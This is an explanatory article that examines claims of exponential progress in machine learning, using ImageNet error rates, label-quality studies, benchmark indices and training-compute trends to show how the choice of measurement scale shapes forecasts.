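# Exponential progress in machine learning and the forecasts drawn from it

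## What it means for capability to double

Machine learning is a branch of artificial intelligence in which programs learn a skill from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Its results have improved quickly since about 2012, first in recognising images and later in handling language, and companies have used it in driverless cars. People often call this improvement exponential, and they commonly forecast that machines will master a given task sooner than most people expect, because most people picture change as a straight line.

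A recent example is *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026). It starts from measurements showing that the length of task, in human working time, that AI systems can complete with an 80% chance of success doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. O'Neill and colleagues infer that AI systems are becoming "over three times more capable each year" and will be more than 1,000 times as capable within six years. The arithmetic is correct, since a seven-month doubling multiplies a quantity by 3.3 in a year and six years contain just over ten doublings. But it is doubtful that a system that can complete tasks twice as long is twice as capable. O'Neill and colleagues add that nobody yet knows whether the trend applies to real-world tasks.

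### Benchmarks and the ImageNet contest

Most evidence about the pace of the field comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems that researchers use to score and compare systems. The best-known benchmark in computer vision grew out of ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted by the noun for what each one shows. ImageNet held about 14 million images by 2014. From 2010 its makers ran a yearly contest on 1,000 of the categories. Entrants trained their programs on about 1.2 million labelled images, then used them to label a separate set whose answers the organisers withheld.

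The contest's main measure was top-5 error, the share of images for which the correct label is not among a system's five best guesses. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) explain in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* that they allowed five guesses because each image was labeled with only one object. With more than a million images, labeling every object was impractical. A photograph labeled "strawberry" might also contain an apple, and a program could not determine which of the two to name.

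The best entry had a top-5 error of 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered the program now known as AlexNet, and its error was 16.4% (15.3% with extra training images). The runner-up, at 26.2%, did slightly worse than the previous year's winner. AlexNet was a deep neural network, made of layers of simple arithmetic units whose connections have adjustable strengths, called parameters. Krizhevsky et al. (2012), in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, report that it had 60 million parameters and that they used graphics chips to speed up training. Russakovsky and colleagues call 2012 a turning point, and the vast majority of entrants in 2013 used networks of the same family.

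### Exponential, linear and S-shaped growth

A quantity grows exponentially when it grows by a constant percentage in each unit of time. Its doubling time, the time it takes to double while it grows at that constant percentage, then stays the same throughout. If T is the doubling time and A₀ the size at the start, the size at time t is

A(t) = A₀ × 2^(t/T)

Something that grows by 10% a month doubles in a little over seven months. *Exponentially counterintuitive*, an essay on why people misjudge such growth, gives the rule of thumb that the doubling time is about 72 divided by the percentage. Exponential growth makes a straight line on a chart with a logarithmic vertical axis, where each equal step upward multiplies the quantity by the same factor. *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* (2025) calls the best-known chart of AI task length remarkable because its points lie near a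 straight line on such an axis.

Linear growth adds a constant amount in each unit of time. The review Inference compares it with doubling, using two series that begin at 1. After ten steps, the series that adds 10 at each step reaches 101, and the one that doubles reaches 1,024.

Few things in the world double indefinitely. An S-curve, also called a logistic curve, is growth that looks exponential at first, then slows and levels off at a ceiling. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows how small a change in the mathematics produces it. Exponential growth obeys dA/dt = kA, so the rate of growth is proportional to the size already reached. Subtract a second term, and the equation becomes

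dA/dt = kA − kA²/K

where K is the ceiling. While A is far below K, the second term is negligible. As A approaches K, the two terms cancel and growth stops. The table adds an S-curve with a ceiling of 100 to the two series from Inference.

| Step | Linear (adds 10) | Exponential (doubles) | S-curve (ceiling 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 21 | 4 | 3.9 |
| 4 | 41 | 16 | 13.9 |
| 6 | 61 | 64 | 39 |
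| 8 | 81 | 256 | 72 |
| 10 | 101 | 1,024 | 91 |

At step 4 the S-curve is 13% below the exponential, a gap that noisy data would easily hide, but by step 10 the exponential is eleven times as high. A forecaster who has only the early rows cannot tell which curve the later rows will follow.

Several S-curves in succession can also look like one exponential. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) suggests that this happened with language models. On this hypothesis, gains from larger models and more data levelled off once further scaling became too expensive, and training models to reason step by step then produced a new rise from 2024. Exponential progress would end if breakthroughs of that size stopped. The combined curve can look much the same whether it has one cause or two, so the chart alone cannot show whether the hypothesis is correct.

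### Why a percentage cannot keep doubling

Accuracy on a benchmark cannot exceed 100%, so a system that answers 60% of the questions correctly cannot double its score. People publish charts that ignore this limit. In March 2026 Ethan Mollick, a professor of management at the Wharton School, presented exponential curves through the scores on four benchmarks. *Large language models are not improving exponentially*, a reply to him, extended the curves. One was for GDPval, a test that compares AI systems with human experts on professional work. It had a doubling time of 237 days and stood at 87% on 5 March, so it would have crossed 100% around 21 April.

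The reply concludes that the scores follow S-curves and therefore, taken at face value, indicate slowing improvement. The scores do follow S-curves, but the inference to slowing improvement is weaker, because scores near a test's maximum must rise more slowly however fast the systems are improving. For example, pupils who all get full marks in arithmetic may still be learning mathematics as fast as before.

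*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025), a preprint that proposes levels of AI autonomy, gives two ways to convert a percentage into something that can grow or shrink exponentially. The first uses the odds, meaning right answers divided by wrong ones. A system at 50% has odds of 1 to 1, and if the odds keep doubling, its accuracy rises to 67%, 80%, 89% and 94%. The second uses the shortfall, the share of answers still wrong. It can keep halving, from 50% to 25% to 12.5% and so on, without ever reaching zero, so the natural counterpart of a doubling time is a halving time.

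Converting accuracy to odds is relevant to the disagreement over Mollick's charts. When the odds of success double at a steady rate, accuracy follows an S-curve exactly. If the last column of the table above is read as a percentage, the odds start at 1 to 99 and double at every step. That record is logistic when plotted as accuracy and exponential when plotted as odds, so both descriptions are correct.

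### How the choice of scale shapes the curve

AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* calculates how many years ahead of trend AlexNet's win was. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives the procedure, which is to divide the new progress by the previous yearly rate, then subtract the time that actually passed. AI Impacts did this for the error itself, its logarithm, and its reciprocal. The reciprocal is the number of images a system labels per mistake, and it went from 3.5 in 2010 to 3.9 in 2011 and 6.1 in 2012.

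| Scale | Change, 2010 to 2011 | Change, 2011 to 2012 | Second change ÷ first | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error, in percentage points | 2.4 | 9.4 | 3.9 | 3 |
| Logarithm of the error (base 2) | 0.13 | 0.65 | 5.1 | 4 |
| Images per mistake | 0.33 | 2.22 | 6.7 | 6 |

AI Impacts considers the raw error the least plausible of the three as a steady trend, because going from 50% wrong to 49% should be easier than halving an error of 2%. It does not choose between the other two, and it calls the shape of the curve before AlexNet "entirely ambiguous". Only two contests came before AlexNet, so the trend for that period rests on a single year's change. Had the 2011 winner done one percentage point better, the first figure in the last column would have been about 1.5 years instead of 3. The organisers also replaced some of the categories between contests, although Russakovsky and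 colleagues regard the results as comparable.

Changing the scale alters where a straight line through past results leads, but not which of two systems is better or when a system passes a fixed mark. If someone at the end of 2011 had extended a straight line through the results of the first two contests, it would have reached an error of 6.7% in 2019 when drawn on the raw error, in 2026 on the logarithm of the error, and in about 2044 on images per mistake. The best entry reached 6.7% in 2014. All three forecasts were too late because none of the lines included AlexNet, but the 25-year gap between the earliest and latest dates comes entirely from the choice of axis.

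Ord finds the same ambiguity in chess. Chess programs have gained Elo points, the usual measure of players' strength, at a roughly constant rate, so some papers report that progress in chess is merely linear. But Elo is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, in which the ratio of two players' strengths equals the odds that one beats the other. Each gain of about 120 points doubles those odds. Steady gains in Elo are therefore exponential gains in the odds of beating a fixed opponent, and Ord sees no clear reason to treat either description as the true one.

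The choice of measurement scale also matters in the dispute over "emergent" abilities, skills that language models seem to acquire suddenly as they get larger. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes how Schaeffer and colleagues scored the same models in two ways. Performance on long answers jumped when measured by accuracy, which gives no credit for a nearly correct answer, but rose smoothly when measured by the number of edits needed to correct the model's answer. But not every jump disappears this way. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) compared accuracy with two continuous measures, including the probability the model gave to the correct answer. On all three, performance turned upward once the model's training error fell below a certain threshold. An upturn that appears on several reasonable scales is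 better evidence of a real change than one that appears on a single scale.

### Whether capability has a unit

Doubling is meaningful only on a scale with a true zero. Measured from absolute zero, a day at 20 °C is less than 4% hotter than a day at 10 °C. The Celsius figure doubles only because the zero of that scale is a convention. Measurement theorists call a scale with a true zero a ratio scale, one with equal steps but an arbitrary zero an interval scale, and one that gives only a ranking an ordinal scale. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) applies this scheme to AI and gives, as an example of an interval scale, a capability score inferred statistically from right and wrong answers. A ten-point gap in such a score may be meaningful, but a doubling is not, because moving the zero would change the ratio.

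Ord identifies two obstacles to any measure of general capability. First, researchers disagree about what intelligence is. François Chollet, for example, defines it as how efficiently a system learns new skills, so a system could have many skills and little intelligence. Second, even if everyone agreed on how to rank all AI systems from least to most intelligent, the ranking would not determine what number to assign each system. If that is right, "three times more capable" has no definite meaning until someone specifies the quantity being compared.

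One reply is that every unit began as a convention. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) notes that the metre was first defined as an agreed fraction of the distance from the pole to the equator, and that people also had to invent the construct of temperature, with freezing and boiling water as familiar reference points. Human performance might supply such points for AI. But the paper also lists obstacles. Even the large international school tests underrepresent the variety of the world's population, and scales for different abilities lack a common unit, so nobody can convert the number of digits a person remembers into a level of self-knowledge. A unit of general capability may be possible, but nobody has established one yet.

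A more practical reply is to measure quantities that already have units instead of capability in general. The 50% time horizon, the length of task that a system completes half the time, is measured in human working time. Another such quantity is miles driven per failure. Ord compares the percentage of correct answers with the mean time between failures, a measure engineers use. A system that improves from 99% to 99.5% correct gains half a percentage point, but doubles the number of tasks it completes per mistake from 100 to 200. The distance between failures is more useful than a percentage to a passenger asleep in a driverless car.

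This second reply works, but only for the quantity measured. Doubling the time between failures makes a system twice as reliable at the tasks tested, under the test's conditions. Ord points out that even an infinite time horizon would mean only perfect reliability on the kinds of task in the test. The system might still be unable to learn from experience as a person does. O'Neill and colleagues start with task length, which has a unit, but they lose the unit when they restate its growth as growth in capability.

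### Resources, scores and work done

Claims of exponential progress also tend to conflate the resources that go into AI systems, the scores the systems get, and the tasks they carry out reliably in the world. O'Neill and colleagues plot indicators of investment, research activity and technical performance on one chart of doubling times. Their figures include training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, which doubled every five to six months in leading models from 2010 to 2024. This is a literal doubling, because operations can be counted from zero. But compute is an input, and scores could rise quickly or slowly as it grows. Its growth might even be necessary to sustain a modest rise in scores.

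Rising scores can also hide rising spending. The reply to Mollick gives the cost per attempt on Pencil Puzzle Bench, a set of logic puzzles and one of his four benchmarks. The top model, a version of GPT-5.4 at its highest effort setting, cost $8.08 per puzzle, while the earlier o3 and o1 cost $0.40 and $0.83 and scored far lower. The top model was also the newest, so these figures cannot separate the effect of better design from that of heavier spending. Still, a chart of scores over time that omits cost cannot show how much of the rise came from spending more.

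The gap between a benchmark score and reliable work is even larger. ImageNet's rules allowed a program five guesses per photograph, which was fair in a contest, but a driverless car has to act on each reading of the road as it comes. If a system makes each decision correctly 99% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it will make 100 decisions without an error about 37% of the time. Halving its error rate raises that only to 61%. Real mistakes are seldom independent and tend to cluster in fog or at unfamiliar junctions, so a benchmark score is a poor substitute for a record of the system's performance on the task itself.

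## Scores on vision benchmarks

The ImageNet contest is the natural place to look for a steady rate of progress in computer vision, because it ran in much the same form every year from 2010 to 2017. Russakovsky and colleagues list the best entries up to 2014, and *Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge (ILSVRC) 2017* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2017) extends the list to 2017.

### The ImageNet error, 2010 to 2017

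| Year | Best top-5 error | Change in percentage points | Change relative to the year before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 28.2% | | |
| 2011 | 25.8% | −2.4 | −9% |
| 2012 | 16.4% | −9.4 | −36% |
| 2013 | 11.7% | −4.7 | −29% |
| 2014 | 6.7% | −5.0 | −43% |
| 2015 | 3.6% | −3.1 | −46% |
| 2016 | 2.99% | −0.6 | −17% |
| 2017 | 2.25% | −0.7 | −25% |

The last figure comes from ImageNet's published results for the 2017 contest. The table leaves out entries that used extra training images, such as the AlexNet entry that scored 15.3%.

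The error fell by a factor of 12.5 over the seven years, which is 3.65 halvings in 84 months, or one every 23 months. This calculation uses only the first and last contests, but a straight line fitted to the logarithms of all eight errors gives a similar halving time of 21 months, and the points lie close to the line.

The yearly gain in ImageNet accuracy shrank from 9.4 percentage points in 2012 to less than one in 2016. This is no evidence of a slowdown, because gains have to shrink as accuracy nears its maximum. On a logarithmic scale, where every halving of the error is the same distance, the ImageNet error rate follows a roughly straight line with a sudden drop in 2012.

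The error halved about every 16 months from 2012 to 2015, but it fell more slowly from 2015 to 2017, at a rate of one halving every 35 months. Two contests are too few to establish a new trend. Fewer teams may also have been competing, since the number of entries dropped from 172 in 2016 to 115 in 2017.

### The claim that performance doubled every seven months

*AI Performance Improvement Exceeds Moore's Law*, a teaching page, puts the doubling time of ImageNet performance at about seven months from 2012 to 2023. That would be 3.4 times the rate of Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years.

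A quantity that doubles every seven months doubles almost 19 times in eleven years, growing by a factor of about half a million. Accuracy cannot have grown that much, because AlexNet already labelled 83.6% of the images correctly, and doubling that would exceed 100%. The claim makes more sense if performance means the number of images labelled per mistake. AlexNet labelled about six images per mistake, so the claim would imply that the best system in 2023 labelled nearly three million.

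The contest's test set had only 100,000 images, and AlexNet got about 16,400 of them wrong. If that number had halved every seven months, it would have reached one after 14 halvings, at the end of 2020. By 2023 the expected number of errors would have been about 0.03. So even if the trend had been real, nobody could have observed its last few years on this test.

The page's own data contradict it. The error falls from 16.4% in 2012 to a low of 0.9%, which is 4.2 halvings in 11 years, or one every 31 to 32 months, slower than Moore's law. The 0.9% figure is uncertain because the page cites no ImageNet paper later than 2016. Its references also include METR, a research organisation known for measuring the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete. The chart may have mistakenly used the seven-month doubling time for task length, though this is a guess.

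The difference matters to anyone who forecasts a date from the rate. Starting from AlexNet's 16.4%, an error of 1% is four halvings away. With a halving time of seven months, the error would have reached 1% early in 2015, but the best entry that year still had an error of 3.6%. With a halving time of 23 months, it would have reached 1% in the middle of 2020.

### What "better than human" rested on

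*AI Performance Improvement Exceeds Moore's Law* also repeats the more familiar claim that machines became "superhuman" at this task in 2015, when their error fell below the human figure of 5.1%, which is one person's error rate.

Russakovsky and colleagues measured the human error rate with a web page that showed a test image beside the list of 1,000 categories, each with 13 example pictures. One annotator practised on 500 images and then labelled 1,500 more, choosing five categories for each. Each image took about a minute, although some breeds of dog took several. GoogLeNet, Google's winning program of 2014, had an error of 6.8% on the same 1,500 images. Another annotator, who practised on only 100 images and labelled 258, had an error of 12.0%, about twice GoogLeNet's on that sample.

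People with no practice do worse still. In AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020), five people tried the task with no time limit, and their median error rate was 19%. They were staff and friends, not a random sample.

The year in which machines overtook people on ImageNet depends on which person they are compared with. AlexNet beat the median beginner in 2012, the 2013 winner matched the less practised annotator, and the 2015 winner beat the better one, with an error rate of 3.6% against 5.1%. The better annotator's rate was measured on 1,500 images, which leaves a margin of about one percentage point either way, so sampling error does not explain the 2015 difference.

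Contest entries might have taken longer to match the combined answers of two people. Russakovsky and colleagues took the 204 images that both annotators had labelled and counted an image as correct if either person got it right. The combined error was 2.4%, and no contest entry reached that level until 2017. But that error amounts to five images, and the researchers thought the benchmark's own label was wrong for two of them.

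The kinds of mistake are more informative than the totals. Of the better annotator's errors, 37% were confusions between similar species or breeds, and another 24% happened because the annotator did not know or had forgotten that the right category was on the list. GoogLeNet rarely made the first kind of error and could not make the second. It struggled instead with small or thin objects, such as an ant on a stem (21% of its errors), photographs altered with colour filters (13%) and things shown as drawings, toys or statues (6%). The annotator made no errors on small objects or drawings. The contest included more than 120 kinds of dog, which favoured a good memory for categories and helped GoogLeNet come within two points of the annotator despite these weaknesses.

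### Whether the gains carried over to new photographs

Researchers tuned their programs to the same ImageNet images for years, which could account for some of the fall in error. To test this, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, an older and smaller benchmark, following the original procedures as closely as they could (*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, 2019). Accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new ImageNet images than on the old ones, and 3 to 15 points lower on the new CIFAR-10 images.

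The newest and most heavily tuned programs lost the least accuracy on the new test set, whereas they should have lost the most if tuning had caused the drop. The ranking of the programs barely changed, and each point gained on the old test set went with more than a point on the new one. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder and that the programs performed badly when difficulty increased even a little.

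This is good evidence that the progress was real, but it weakens the case for any particular halving time. Suppose that a program's error fell from 20% to 10% on the old images and from 33% to 21% on the new ones. These figures are invented, but they fit the pattern that Recht and colleagues describe. The error fell by more percentage points on the new images (12 against 10) but by a smaller proportion (36% against 50%), so the halving time would be about 50% longer on the new images. A rate measured on one set of photographs may not hold for another, even one collected in the same way.

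### Wrong labels and the ceiling

Every score in the contest measures agreement with the labels, so wrong labels limit how low the error can go. Researchers who later checked the labels directly found many more mistakes than Russakovsky and colleagues, who found five wrong labels among the 1,500 images of the human experiment, or 0.3%, and thought the problem was tiny. Russakovsky and colleagues found theirs by inspecting the errors of GoogLeNet and the annotator, and a wrong label causes no error if it is among the five guesses.

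They mostly worked with the validation set, 50,000 images with public labels that researchers use to test programs outside the contest. The usual measure is top-1 accuracy, the share of images for which the program's best guess matches the label. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020), by Beyer and colleagues, describes new labels that allow several correct answers per image. The team collected guesses from a group of strong image-recognition programs and paid online workers to judge which guesses fitted each image.

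Beyer and colleagues then scored the original labels against the new ones, just as they scored each program's answers. The best recent programs agreed with the new labels more often than the original labels did. Past that point, a higher score on the original labels may only mean that a program has become better at reproducing their mistakes. Beyer and colleagues found that gains on the original labels still correlated with gains on the new ones, but less closely than in earlier years.

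In *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022), Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues reviewed by hand every remaining mistake made by a network with three billion parameters and a top-1 accuracy of 89.5%. The network made 676 apparent mistakes on 20,000 validation images for which earlier researchers had recorded several acceptable labels. A panel of five discussed each case on which its members disagreed. In one case, the network had answered "taxi" for a yellow car with no taxi sign. The panel identified the city from a bridge in the background and found pictures of that city's taxis with the same car model and number plate design.

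The panel decided that in 298 of the 676 cases (44%) the program was right, the answer was unclear or the label was wrong. Removing these cases from the error count lowered the error rate from 3.7% to 2.1% with no change to the program. An improvement of that size would have taken about a year and a half at the pace of the ImageNet contest.

*Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) is the most recent and most thorough check so far. The team trained seven annotators, who relabelled the whole validation set. The paper reports that about 12% of the original labels are wrong, that a third of the images show objects from more than one category, and that 3.8% show nothing from any of the 1,000 categories. One photograph labelled as a Saharan horned viper actually shows a sidewinder, an American snake that looks almost identical, which the annotators confirmed by tracing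 the picture to a wildlife biologist in Utah. Few of the annotators had expert knowledge of animals, and a second round of checking is still under way, so the figures may change slightly.

The 2017 contest winner had a top-5 error of 2.25%, lower than the 3.8% of validation images that had no correct answer. If the test images resemble the validation images, about 3.8% of them also had no correct answer, and the winner must have been marked correct on at least 1.5% of the test set for naming something that was not in the picture. This is probably because the program had learned the labellers' habits from 1.2 million training images labelled in the same way, and because five guesses left room for both the expected wrong answer and the right one.

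Volkov and colleagues' rescoring supports the same conclusion. With the corrected labels, top-1 accuracy rises by at most 1.2% for programs trained on ImageNet's own labels, but by 5 to 6% for language models that also accept images. Apparently, the language models had given right answers that were marked wrong under the old labels. But part of the rise occurs because the new scoring accepts any one of several valid labels.

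The effect of bad labels on a trend is easy to work out. Let F be the share of images that a program will get "wrong" however good it is, E₀ the rest of the error at the start, and T the true halving time. The measured error is then

E(t) = F + E₀ × 2^(−t/T)

Take F as 1.6%, the size of Vasudevan and colleagues' correction, and let the true error start at 8%.

| Halving times elapsed | True error | Measured error | Fall in measured error |
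|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8% | 9.6% | |
| 1 | 4% | 5.6% | 42% |
| 2 | 2% | 3.6% | 36% |
| 3 | 1% | 2.6% | 28% |
| 4 | 0.5% | 2.1% | 19% |

The program improves at a constant rate throughout, but the measured error appears to stall. This may be part of what happened to ImageNet after 2015, but the contest results alone cannot confirm it, because a real slowdown would have produced the same curve. Similarly, the best error on MNIST, a much older set of handwritten digits, fell from about 0.7% in 1998 to 0.4% in five years, then took about ten more to reach 0.23%.

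Researchers call a benchmark saturated when the best systems score so high that it no longer separates them. On ImageNet in 2017, first and second place were 0.23 percentage points apart, or about 230 images out of 100,000, which is more than chance would explain with that many images. But the gap is far smaller than the share of doubtful labels, so it is hard to say what the winner was better at.

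### Mistakes that people would not make

Bad labels account for only some of the remaining error. Vasudevan and colleagues confirmed 378 of the program's mistakes and rated 41% of them as major, meaning that a person who understood the categories would find the answer obviously wrong. For example, the program mistook pieces of dough for a jigsaw puzzle. The share was 36% for a second leading program.

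Most of the 378 mistakes were confusions between similar things, such as two breeds of large white dog. In another 14%, the object belonged to none of the 1,000 categories and the program chose the nearest one, such as "hamster" for a chinchilla. A further 14% seemed to come from the surroundings. For example, the program answered "desktop computer" for a picture that showed a desk, a mouse and a monitor but no desktop computer. The rest involved unusual examples of their category.

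The major mistakes affect about 150 of 20,000 images, or one in 130. That rate is high for a machine that acts on what it sees, though it would be low for a photo album. Vasudevan and colleagues collected 68 such images that several of the best programs got wrong. They argued that future programs should get nearly all of them right, but the best programs in 2022 were far from doing so.

Language models that accept images have since become good enough to correct people. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* follows an earlier study by the same group, in which trained annotators re-examined difficult images where they had disagreed with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024. They accepted the model's answer about half the time and judged it wrong the rest. The researchers chose hard images, so this result does not give an overall error rate. Later models may also do better. But people and models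 made different enough errors that Volkov and colleagues now use both, with the model suggesting answers and a person deciding.

The new labels also mark objects that appear only as a reflection, toy or drawing, or that a viewer can identify only by reading text in the picture. Toys and drawings were among the things that GoogLeNet misclassified in 2014 but the human annotator recognized easily. With these labels, researchers can measure each weakness separately instead of inferring it from a handful of errors.

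### Finding objects in photographs and video

Naming one object in a photograph was the easiest task ImageNet's organisers set. In the localisation task, a program also had to draw a box around the object. In the detection task, it had to find every object in the image that belonged to any of 200 kinds. A video version, with 30 kinds of object, ran from 2015.

Detection needs a different score, because a program can fail both by missing objects and by reporting objects that are not there. A box counts as correct if its overlap with the true box is more than half of the area the two cover together. Precision is the share of the program's boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of the real objects that it finds. A program that reports more boxes usually gains recall and loses precision. Average precision is the area under the curve that plots precision against recall, and would be 100%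 for a perfect program. The organisers averaged it over all kinds of object.

| Task | Measure | First result | 2017 result | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name the object | Top-5 error | 28.2% (2010) | 2.25% | 23 months |
| Name it and draw a box | Error | 42.5% (2011) | 6.2% | 26 months |
| Find all objects of 200 kinds | Mean average precision | 22.6% (2013) | 73.2% | 31 months |
| Find objects of 30 kinds in video | Mean average precision | 68% (2015) | 82% | 29 months |

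For the last two rows, the halving time is the time in which the gap between the score and 100% halves. This gap is a looser measure than an error rate, because average precision is not the share of images a model gets right.

The four rates are closer than one might expect for such different tasks, and none is near seven months. But they come from short and uneven records. The video score rose from 68% to 81% in one year and to 82% in the next, so its 29 months averages a large gain and a very small one. When the organisers also required programs to follow each object from frame to frame, the best score in 2017 was only 64%. In photographs, the best detection score rose from 66% in 2016 to 73% in 2017, but one team made all of that gain, and the runner-up scored 66%, the same as the previous year's best.

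The first big jump in detection, from 22.6% to 43.9% in 2014, also had more than one cause. The organisers had enlarged the training set, and the winner used additional images as well. Russakovsky and colleagues separated the effects by comparing the same programs with and without the extra data. Each of the two changes added between one and four points. By contrast, one team gained almost six points in a year by improving its method while using the same data. Most of the 21-point rise therefore came from new methods.

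Results also varied widely among the 200 kinds of object included in the average. The best average precision of any entry up to 2014 was 92.7% for butterflies and as low as 8% for the hardest kinds, which included flutes, nails, lamps and backpacks. Someone who wants to know when a machine will manage a particular job needs the scores for the objects in that job, which can be far from the average.

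### An index of thousands of benchmarks

A single contest may be unrepresentative, and it eventually ends. In *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, Douglas and Verstyuk (2025) tried to avoid both problems by building an index of the whole field, much as a stock index is built from share prices. Their data came from Papers With Code, a website that collected published results, and covered 8,858 combinations of a task and a dataset, such as image classification on ImageNet.

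They calculated the index day by day. For each combination, they recorded the percentage improvement whenever a new result beat the previous best. They averaged the day's improvements, giving more weight to combinations with many published results. To get the day's growth rate, they multiplied this average by the number of combinations that had improved that day and divided it by the number of combinations added to the collection in the past year. The index compounds these daily rates.

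Douglas and Verstyuk report that machine learning benchmarks, measured this way, grew at a roughly constant rate of 26 to 32% a year, doubling about every 2.5 to 3 years. Over the five decades of their data, the yearly numbers of AI papers and patents doubled only about every ten years, although patents have grown about as fast as the benchmarks since 2012.

The doubling time is hard to interpret because the index's growth depends partly on whether each group of researchers reports accuracy or errors. If the best accuracy on a test rises from 98% to 99%, the formula gives an improvement of about 1%. If the same results were reported as errors, falling from 2% to 1%, it would give 50%. The index uses accuracy for ImageNet, which rose from 71.8% to 97.7% over the eight contests, far short of doubling, while the error rate on the same images fell to less than a tenth of its initial value.

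The index can also keep growing while every benchmark in it levels off, as Douglas and Verstyuk point out. Each score has a maximum, which programs have already reached on MNIST, but the collection keeps expanding with new tasks and datasets. A new benchmark usually starts with low scores and offers large early gains. A steady rise in the index can therefore come from a long succession of S-curves, and some of it reflects how quickly researchers invent tests that their programs cannot yet pass.

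Douglas and Verstyuk cite a 2022 paper by Ott and colleagues, *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, on the turnover of benchmarks. In Douglas and Verstyuk's own data, only 1,106 of the 8,858 combinations have ten or more results. For the other seven in eight, it is very hard to tell steady growth from a plateau, or a test that has become too easy from one that people stopped using. ImageNet is an exception, with eight yearly contests and a decade of studies of its labels.

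Even taken at face value, the index does not support the claims of faster progress in machine learning. Its doubling time is longer than the roughly two years that Douglas and Verstyuk give for computing power, so scores across the field rose more slowly than the computing power available to produce them.

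## Training compute and algorithmic efficiency

The computing power used to train models has grown far faster than scores on vision benchmarks, and it is easier to measure. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, estimate that training AlexNet took about 4.7 × 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, estimates that training Grok 4, a language model xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶. That is about a billion times as much, or 30 doublings in under 13 years, at a rate of about one every five months.

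### The growth of training compute

Two systems are too few to establish a trend, and early estimates based on more systems disagreed. In 2018 Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI published *AI and Compute*, which covered 15 systems. They found that training compute had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, growing 300,000-fold. Growth then slowed. GPT-3, the system that used the most training compute in 2020, needed only 1.5 times as much as AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that had used the most in 2017. At the rate Amodei and Hernandez found, training compute would have grown about 1,500-fold in those three years.

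*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) explained the discrepancy using a larger sample of 123 systems going back to 1952. Starting with AlphaGo in late 2015, a few large companies trained systems with 10 to 100 times as much compute as other systems of the time. A small sample that includes these larger systems only near its end will show a steeper rise than either group had on its own. Sevilla and colleagues therefore fitted a separate trend to each group.

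| Systems | Period | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 19 systems from before deep learning | 1952–2010 | 21 months |
| 15 systems in OpenAI's sample | 2012–2018 | 3.4 months |
| 72 systems of ordinary size | 2010–2022 | 5.7 months |
| 16 unusually large systems | 2015–2022 | 9.9 months |
| Leading language models | since 2020 | 5.2 months |

They drew the line between large and ordinary systems partly by intuition and were not confident in it. Without the split, training compute doubled every 5.6 months from 2010 to 2022. The last row of the table comes from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), which reports fivefold growth a year, with a 90% interval of four- to sixfold, or a doubling time between 4.6 and 6 months. Compute has therefore doubled roughly every half year since about 2010, through the change from image recognisers to language models, and no benchmark score has followed such a steady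 trend for as long.

Most of the growth in training compute has come from higher spending. According to Epoch AI, the cost of training rises 3.5-fold a year, while the performance per dollar of AI chips has risen 49% a year since 2023. Multiplying 3.5 by 1.49 gives 5.2, which matches the annual growth in compute.

This pace may not continue. The computing power of all the AI chips sold each quarter has grown only 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the largest training runs keep growing fivefold a year, their share of new computing power will double every year. The leading companies can outgrow the chip industry for a while by taking a bigger share of its output, but Epoch AI expects their growth to depend more closely on total production within a few years. Training runs have also become about 40% longer each year, which accounts for about a third of the growth since 2018. Epoch AI calculates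 that runs longer than about nine months are uneconomic and that developers will reach that limit around 2027. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that fivefold annual growth until 2030 would allow training runs about 3,000 times as large as today's. To reach that size, developers would need more chips to replace the growth that had come from longer runs.

### Measuring efficiency by retraining old networks

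Developers have also learned to get more out of each operation. Algorithmic efficiency doubles when the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halves. The most direct way to measure it is to choose an old result and see how much compute newer methods need to reproduce it.

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, measured how much compute newer networks needed to match AlexNet's accuracy. They retrained AlexNet and used its top-5 accuracy, 79.1%, as the target. (The contest entry had reached 83.6%.) Then they trained newer networks from published code and noted when each one reached the target. They calculated compute by multiplying the operations per image by the number of images in the training set and the number of passes through it.

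GoogLeNet did 2.6 times as much arithmetic per pass as AlexNet but needed only one eleventh as many passes, so it reached the target with 4.3 times less compute. EfficientNet-b0, from 2019, needed half as much arithmetic per pass as AlexNet and one twenty-second as many passes, which made it 44 times as efficient. Hernandez and Brown report this gain as a doubling of efficiency every 16 months. Under Moore's law, hardware would have become 11 times as efficient over the same seven years.

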